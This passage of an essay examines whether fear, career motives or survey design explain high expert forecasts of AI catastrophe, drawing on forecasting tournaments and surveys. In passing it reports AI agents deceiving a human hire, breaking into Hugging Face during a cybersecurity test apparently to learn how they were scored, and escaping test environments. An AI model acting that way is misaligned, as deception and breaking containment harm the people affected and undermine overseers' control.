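Coxon insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that the risks can be real while the warnings still help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. Serazio's reasoning is that an AI able to wipe out civilization would also seem able to handle everyday work such as email.

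In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the reward for predicting AI catastrophe is a sense of importance. According to Ball, the technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose work nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. On this view, they think AI is so dangerous because their own genius produced it.

Wanting to belong could also affect forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community.

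People can make these gains without wanting a catastrophe. Most people who forecast extinction presumably dread it, so desirability bias (expecting what one wants) would lower their forecasts.

Suppose a researcher has told her colleagues for ten years that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone. When she reads that an AI system has broken out of a test environment, she may be pleased that events support her forecast and also frightened for her children. Someone who calls her forecast wishful has to say what she is wishing for. She probably doesn't want the catastrophe itself to happen, since no one would be left to credit her for predicting it.

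The possible wishes would also affect her forecast differently:

- If she wants attention, she may say 30% while privately believing 10%, so only her public answer is biased.
- If she wants to belong, her number should move towards her new colleagues' numbers when she changes jobs.
- If she wants her work to matter, she may overestimate how powerful AI will become. That could raise her hopes of curing diseases along with her fear of extinction.

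### The charge against low forecasts

*Why They Disagree* also includes six speakers who argue that complacency and denial are holding back AI safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes a similar case in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). AI researchers and executives earn their living from a technology that regulation might slow, and he says any ethics panel would flag this as a conflict of interest.

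Ng thinks people in the industry exaggerate the danger because of money, and Yampolskiy thinks they play it down for the same reason. Both effects are plausible. A company may want investors to think its product is powerful enough to end the world and regulators to think it won't. We can't tell which effect is larger just from knowing that the company has a lot of money at stake.

Yampolskiy also blames confirmation bias, in which people interpret information to fit what they already think, and optimism bias, in which they think they are at less risk than others, as when a smoker believes that it is other smokers who will get cancer. Optimism bias fits extinction poorly, because nobody can expect to be safer than average if everyone dies. Other well-known biases fit better. People tend to overestimate their control over events, stick with failing projects and grow fond of things they see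 often, and each of these tendencies could make developers too confident in a system they have worked on for years.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, said in 2023 that he had read a draft of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the arguments but kept working as before, "somehow looking the other way." At the time, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

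In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says that taking the danger seriously meant questioning the value of his own work, and that people tend to take comfort in reassuring arguments instead. He also writes about his grandchild, then 20 months old, and says that some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away.

A critic could say that Bengio's love for his grandchild now makes him too pessimistic, and Bengio could answer that pride in his work used to make him too optimistic. Both could be true, and Bengio asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

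People who expect a catastrophe can also have reasons to hope they are wrong. Someone who thinks safe AI would cure their parents' illnesses has a strong motive to believe it's safe to build. Amodei, for example, thinks there is a "hugely better world" beyond the risks.

Some disagreements may have little to do with motives. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals were. Someone who has never heard this argument may think a catastrophe unlikely without being in denial. But people may also avoid reading about a subject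 they find unpleasant, so their ignorance of the argument could still have a motive.

### What a motive can show

An insurance agent who warns a family that their street might flood has a reason to exaggerate, but the agent's commission doesn't affect the risk of a flood. If the agent shows them the flood records, they can check the records and mostly ignore the commission, though they might ask whether the agent left out any years. They need to consider the commission when the agent just says "20%", because they then have to decide how far to trust the agent.

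Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) disputes the evidence for one such story and also suggests a motive for telling it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it an account and a fake name. OpenAI left these instructions out of its published version, and the essay suggests it did so because a scary story is good advertising. The transcripts weaken Harari's story. The advertising motive may explain why the story spread, but it isn't evidence that the story is wrong.

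Most people can't check the arguments about AI themselves, so they treat a forecast from someone like Hubinger as testimony. In that case, a motive can reduce how much the forecast counts. Suppose a listener thinks there's a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. A researcher then warns that it will. If researchers are three times as likely to give this warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the listener should triple the odds:

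3 ÷ (3 + 19) ≈ 14%.

Now suppose the researcher would have given the warning either way, because it brings attention. The warning is then not evidence for or against danger, so the listener should stay at 5%. Someone who argues that there is no danger because doomers want attention is mistaking the warning for evidence of safety.

A bias would usually distort a forecast without making it worthless. If studies showed that forecasters like this one inflate the odds by half, a listener could correct the forecast by dividing its odds by 1.5. A forecast of 10% would become about 7%, and one of 50% would become 40%.

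To make a correction like this, the listener needs to know in which direction the motive shifts the forecast and by how much. Ng and Lewis both describe ways a forecast could become too high, but neither estimates by how much. Bengio doesn't estimate the size of denial's effect either. Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says this is why he usually argues about policies on their merits.

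A warning's popularity also doesn't show whether it is true. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon, with far less effect. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, his post warning that the world was in peril got about a million views. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's warning may have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so getting a hundred times as many views didn't make Coxon's warning any more or less credible than Sharma's.

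### An objection that doesn't depend on motives

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that governments shouldn't rely on probability estimates of AI catastrophe because nobody has a sound way to produce them. This argument would apply even if every forecaster were calm and had nothing to gain.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no group of similar events for extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from a large asteroid without having seen one hit, because they understand the physics and can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction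 from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the tournament's experienced forecasters.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because a forecaster can have one and still make large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk.

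A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only 1% of events have a probability below 1%. On those events, the second forecaster's score is worse by at most 0.01², or 0.0001, on average. Across all events, the difference is therefore at most

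0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001.

Luck affects scores so much more than this that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some scoring rules encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of their range. This isn't necessarily exaggeration, though. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is probably 0.1%, but that there's a one-in-ten chance it is 10%. Their average is

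0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

This average is about eleven times the figure they think most likely, but they should still bet at that probability, as with the flood planner. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the score rewards people for reporting it.

Surveys have other problems that don't involve fear. The research organization AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey on the future of AI, and 2,778 did. Half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, says he declined because many of the questions took the doomers' perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher,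 suspects that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answers that it's important to know whether most AI researchers are worried, and that her team invited more people than in earlier surveys to make this one more representative.

Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss bias, as a separate point. They say people who already worry about AI may be more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts, and then hear their worries repeated there. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think the burden of proof is on people who use high forecasts to justify restricting freedom.

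That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it doesn't make the low forecasts more reliable. Someone who says 0.01% has no better group of similar events to work from than someone who says 10%. A reader who commented on the essay raised a related question: how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if it is so hard to estimate?

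## Could these effects explain high forecasts of AI catastrophe?

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess." Fear can easily affect a guess. But most of the effects psychologists have measured are small, and some would lower a forecast, so it isn't obvious that they could produce a number like Hinton's.

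### How high the forecasts are

Well-known people's forecasts cover almost the whole scale. Scribner lists 99.99% from Yampolskiy and 10–25% from Amodei, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Journalists have a reason to quote the most striking numbers, so surveys are a better guide to what forecasters usually think.

The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

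Forecasters gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures, which assume neither scenario.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, defined a catastrophe in nearly the same way. The medians in the first two rows below come from Rose Hadshar's write-up of the tournament's AI forecasts, which she wrote with the institute.

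| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, overall | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

People in the tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts.

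AI researchers in general don't seem calmer than that. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report more results from AI Impacts' 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

There are two gaps to explain. The experts in the tournament thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and some prominent people give much higher numbers than the typical expert. For example, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is well above the 5% that the 2026 experts gave for 2050, even though those experts were assuming rapid progress and forecasting a less extreme disaster.

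### Bracing for the end of the world

Bracing is the least likely explanation, because people usually brace for personal news that is about to arrive. Extinction has no set date, and nobody would survive it to feel the disappointment that bracing is meant to soften.

AI researchers might brace for nearer setbacks, though. Someone waiting for a vote on an AI safety law may tell herself that it will fail. If she then imagines a world without the law, she may also judge extinction more likely. Nobody seems to have tested whether bracing for one piece of news makes people more pessimistic about events decades later.

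If bracing were important, forecasts should also rise as powerful AI gets closer, but the table shows no such rise. In 2022, experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050. In 2026, after AI had improved enormously, experts gave a 2% chance. These were different experts, so the fall may not mean that anyone became less worried.

### What forecasters have learned

Some people have become more worried about AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI very soon. Before attributing a change like this to fear, we should ask what happened in the meantime.

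Two months earlier, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Someone who had expected AI systems to stay inside their test environments had good reason to change their mind.

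Suppose such a break-in is twice as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe as it is otherwise. A person who thought the chance of a catastrophe was 5% should double the odds from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, a probability of nearly 10%. The factor of two is made up, but the example shows that one surprising event can reasonably change a forecast a lot.

Surveys from before the summer don't reflect this news. The experts surveyed in 2026 had finished answering by June 10. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security leaders, also closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

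Even without such incidents, forecasters have come to expect AI to matter more than they previously thought. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for a second time, about nine months after the first. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

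Recent progress in AI explains this better than fear of a catastrophe, which is a poor explanation because the scale measures how much AI will change society and not whether the change will be bad. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model before the survey had closed.

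### How much the badness of extinction could add

People give slightly higher probabilities to worse outcomes, and extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be. To see what this might do to a forecast, we can borrow the largest severity effect from the experiments. In the first £5 game, the threat of a loss raised the average estimate from 37.2% to 45.7%. In odds, that is a rise from 0.592 to 0.842, or a factor of

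0.842 ÷ 0.592 ≈ 1.42.

If extinction had the same effect on someone who would otherwise forecast 5%, their odds would rise from 0.053 to 0.075, and their forecast to about 7%. A forecast of 0.38% would rise to 0.54%.

This effect is much too small to explain the gap in the tournament. Going from 0.38% to 3% multiplies the odds by about 8, which would require applying the effect six times in a row. It also explains little of Hubinger's forecast, because removing the effect from a 10% forecast would still leave about 7%.

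But this assumes that the effect multiplies the odds by the same amount for tiny probabilities and extreme stakes. Nobody has tested that, and a £5 stake is a poor proxy for human extinction. If severity added a fixed number of percentage points instead, the 8.5 points from the game would turn 0.38% into almost 9%, more than enough to explain the gap.

The forecasts are evidence against that second possibility. If the thought of extinction added 8.5 points to everyone's answer, nobody would answer below 8.5%. But half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, so severity can't have added several points to their answers, although it could still do so for people who react to it more strongly.

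Extinction would be equally bad for experts and superforecasters, so its severity alone should raise both groups' forecasts and leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged. To explain the gap, someone would have to show that the experts dread extinction more, or that dread affects their forecasts more.

The superforecasters also put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. Extinction is equally bad from either cause, so something other than severity must account for the difference. They might find AI scarier because it is new, or they might have thought that a nuclear war would leave more survivors. Their forecasts for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity fit the second explanation, since they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause one (4%) than AI (2.13%).

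### Public warnings

Like the flood planner, someone warning about AI may state a higher probability than they believe because underestimating the risk would do more harm than overestimating it. They can also overstate it by more than the planner can, because the risk from AI is much more uncertain.

Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. She finds it as likely to be in the lower part of that range, from 0.1% to 1%, as in the upper part, from 1% to 10%, and she spreads her uncertainty in the same way within each part. Her average is then about 2.1%. If she considers an underestimate four times as bad as an overestimate, as the planner did, she should report the number with four fifths of her uncertainty below it:

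0.1% × 100^0.8 ≈ 4%.

Caution would nearly double the number she gives, a larger change than the severity effect would make. It would also affect her warning more than her belief. In an anonymous survey that no government would act on, she would have little reason to say 4%.

Forecasters have recently had more reason to think about their audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how researchers had long discussed these numbers among themselves before the September warnings brought them to lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. This wider audience could be why the numbers in the news are higher than those in the surveys.

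However, the comparison is between different people. To know whether Hubinger exaggerates in public, we would need to know what Hubinger says in private. Some people with large audiences also have reasons to understate the risk. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists famous people's forecasts and gives the figure for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, only as more than 0%. An executive may not want to tell customers and regulators anything more exact.

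### Whether frightened people give higher numbers

Fear could raise or lower a forecast of catastrophe. People in a fearful mood tend to see more risk everywhere, but the people who faced electric shocks reported danger too rarely, apparently because it was comforting to think they were safe. If helplessness encourages such denial, fear might push safety researchers, who think they can do something about AI, towards higher forecasts than other people. This is speculation that nobody has tested in an experiment.

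The 2026 surveys allow a crude check. If a gloomy attitude to AI produced high forecasts of harm, the group that liked AI least should have given the highest forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups what overall effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years, and how likely it was that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

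| | Expect AI's effect to be positive | Median chance of a major harm event |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public | 42.0% | 35% |
| Experts | 57.5% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% |

The superforecasters were the most hopeful about AI and also gave the highest chance of a disaster, which is the opposite of the order we would expect if pessimism explained the forecasts. There are only three groups, and people who know more about AI may expect both more good and more harm from it. Within each group, more frightened people could still have given higher forecasts. But a person can evidently expect AI to do serious harm without being pessimistic about it in general.

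Similarly, Grace and colleagues report that about two thirds of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

### What the question does to the answer

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than any of the effects above. The same 29 or 30 experts in the tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance of a catastrophe, so a headline about "AI doom" could report a number four times as high depending on which result it used. Scribner notes that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

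Forecasts differ even more when researchers leave more for the reader to interpret. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 24 kinds of risk, including inequality, unemployment, weapons and cyberattacks, and gave each more than a 5% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes even if people took practical steps against it. On the present course, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, according to a chart that Scribner reproduces. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030.

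One figure is about 70 times the other for the same few years, probably because the two groups of experts were thinking of very different events. Inequality, for example, can be catastrophic without killing a tenth of humanity. The gap between the figures is therefore not a good measure of how much more frightened one group was than the other.

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording more carefully by randomly giving researchers one of three versions of its question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. One version asked only about the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each version's median in 2023 was either 5% or 10%. That is reassuringly stable compared with the public's estimate, which a new answer format cut by a factor of 600,000. But a doubling from 5% to 10% is still more than the severity effect would add.

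(The jump from 5% to 10% may also look bigger than it is. People like round numbers, so if nearly half of a group says 5% or less and most of the rest say 10% or more, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other.)

When a survey doesn't ask for a probability, extinction may hardly come up. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential risk was not what worried them most. This is compatible with the other surveys, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about something they consider almost certain, such as false information. But it suggests that many of the researchers whose estimates produced the 5% medians don't live in dread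 of extinction.

Forecasts also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within the next decade, but a few paragraphs later describes it as a forecast for 2030. That shortens the period from ten years to about four, and makes Hubinger seem much more frightened than the original post does.

### Who becomes an expert

High forecasts among people who work on AI safety may have little to do with what the work does to them. People who already expect a disaster are more likely to choose that career. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer science students put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, which makes the average 2.9%. If 50 of the worried students and 18 of the others go into AI safety, the average in the field will be

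(50 × 20% + 18 × 1%) ÷ 68 ≈ 15%.

The field's average is then five times the students' average, although nobody has changed their mind. We can't tell from this whether the 100 worried students were right. They may have read better arguments than the others, or they may have already been anxious, in which case fear did shape the field's forecasts, but at an earlier stage.

The same process can make other groups too calm. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone may refuse to help build it, so those who remain in AI companies will tend to think it's safe. Who replies can also skew survey results. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. In the tournament, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and it's hard to know what the missing experts would have said.

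High forecasts may also cause anxiety. Someone who calmly concludes that AI has a 20% chance of killing their children will probably become anxious afterwards. So a survey finding that people with a high p(doom) were more anxious would not by itself show that anxiety had raised their forecasts. Bengio, for example, describes being shocked by new AI systems and changing his forecast before he became distressed about his grandchild. His memory of the order could be wrong, so it would be better to measure the same people's anxiety and forecasts before and after they encounter the arguments for AI catastrophe.

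If fear or ignorance kept one side from seeing the other's point, a long and careful discussion might bring them together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Neither side's views changed much, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. So the disagreement isn't only due to people not having heard the arguments, but its persistence doesn't show whether either side is biased.

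### Whether worried people forecast worse

If fear distorts people's judgment about AI, the most worried forecasters might also do worse on questions whose answers can be checked. An early result from the tournament seemed to support this. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar reports that those who did this best gave lower chances of extinction from AI. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts.

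But that top fifth included only five experts. Guessing what other people think is also a different skill from being right about AI. The superforecasters were better at guessing mainly because they predicted one another well, which Hadshar suggests could be because they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts for years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a report that scored the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely people thought the various long-term disasters were, so people who worried more about AI were neither better nor worse forecasters.

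Experts, the more worried group, forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such tests of AI, experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

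The experts expected too little AI progress, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if dread had made them exaggerate AI's abilities. They may expect more change than superforecasters do, whether it's good or bad. On clean energy, where fast progress would be welcome, experts were further off than superforecasters because they were too hopeful. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

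The experts' better record on AI progress doesn't make them right about extinction, which also depends on whether powerful AI would turn against people or escape their control. AI results in mathematics contests are little evidence about that. The superforecasters' underestimates of progress still matter somewhat, because their extinction forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve. In a follow-up survey, their median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070, while the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. Disagreement about the speed of progress therefore explains some of the gap, but the experts' figure was still six times as high.

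Later results are similar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. Most of the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected less progress on such tests than there was. People who worry about AI don't seem to have an unrealistic view of what it can do.

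### How to test a single forecaster

All of this is about groups, but critics usually have a particular person in mind. A fair test of that person would need many of their forecasts about events that differ only in whether they're good or bad.

For example, an experimenter could ask a researcher for the chance that an AI system will run a laboratory without supervision by 2029. A coin flip would decide whether the question describes this as a step towards curing cancer or towards new biological weapons. After many such questions, including some that mention no consequences, the experimenter would compare the researcher's answers across the three types of question, as other experiments compare groups of people.

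Detecting even the largest laboratory effect in one person would take many questions. Suppose a person's answers to comparable questions typically differ from their average by a factor of about 2.7 in the odds, which is a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of the odds. The severity effect multiplies the odds by 1.42, a difference of 0.35 on that scale. With n questions of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), so n has to be about 65 for 0.35 to be twice the standard error. The experimenter would therefore need around 130 questions in total. Few people would answer that many, and most would guess the purpose long before the end.

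The Forecasting Research Institute has come fairly close to asking the same people about both feared and wished-for outcomes. After its survey on catastrophes, the same panel forecast the benefits of AI for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If AI progress is rapid, the forecasts point to a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases. A panelist who gives high chances to both catastrophes and cures probably just thinks AI will be powerful. One who gives high chances only to catastrophes might be fearful, but might also have a good argument that cures are harder.

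An easier test is to ask someone for her forecast as a percentage and, some weeks later, ask her to fill in the X in "1 in X". If she says 5% and then 1 in 10,000, she doesn't have a stable belief that fear could have inflated. Matching answers, such as 5% and 1 in 20, would at least suggest that the format isn't the problem.

A researcher could check whether a forecaster exaggerates in public by comparing her public estimate with one she gives in an anonymous survey. She might remember her public estimate and repeat it, so her decisions could be more revealing. A bet on extinction wouldn't help, because she couldn't collect if she won. But someone who really thinks there's a 50% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years should be less interested in saving for retirement and more willing to take a loan due in year eleven.

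Finally, her near-term forecasts can be scored, but they need to cover harm as well as progress. The tournament's resolved questions on AI were mostly about test scores, which few people fear. Better questions would be how many people AI-assisted cyberattacks will injure next year, or whether another group of agents will break out of a test. If she repeatedly overestimates such harms but forecasts test scores accurately, fear becomes a much better explanation for her p(doom).

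Forecasts by AI models could be compared with human forecasts on questions that can't be scored yet. In September 2026, the institute launched a dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts by several language models, and it says the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters. Models have no careers in AI safety or grandchildren to bias their forecasts, but they learned about AI catastrophes from human writing, so their forecasts may reflect people's fears as well as their arguments.
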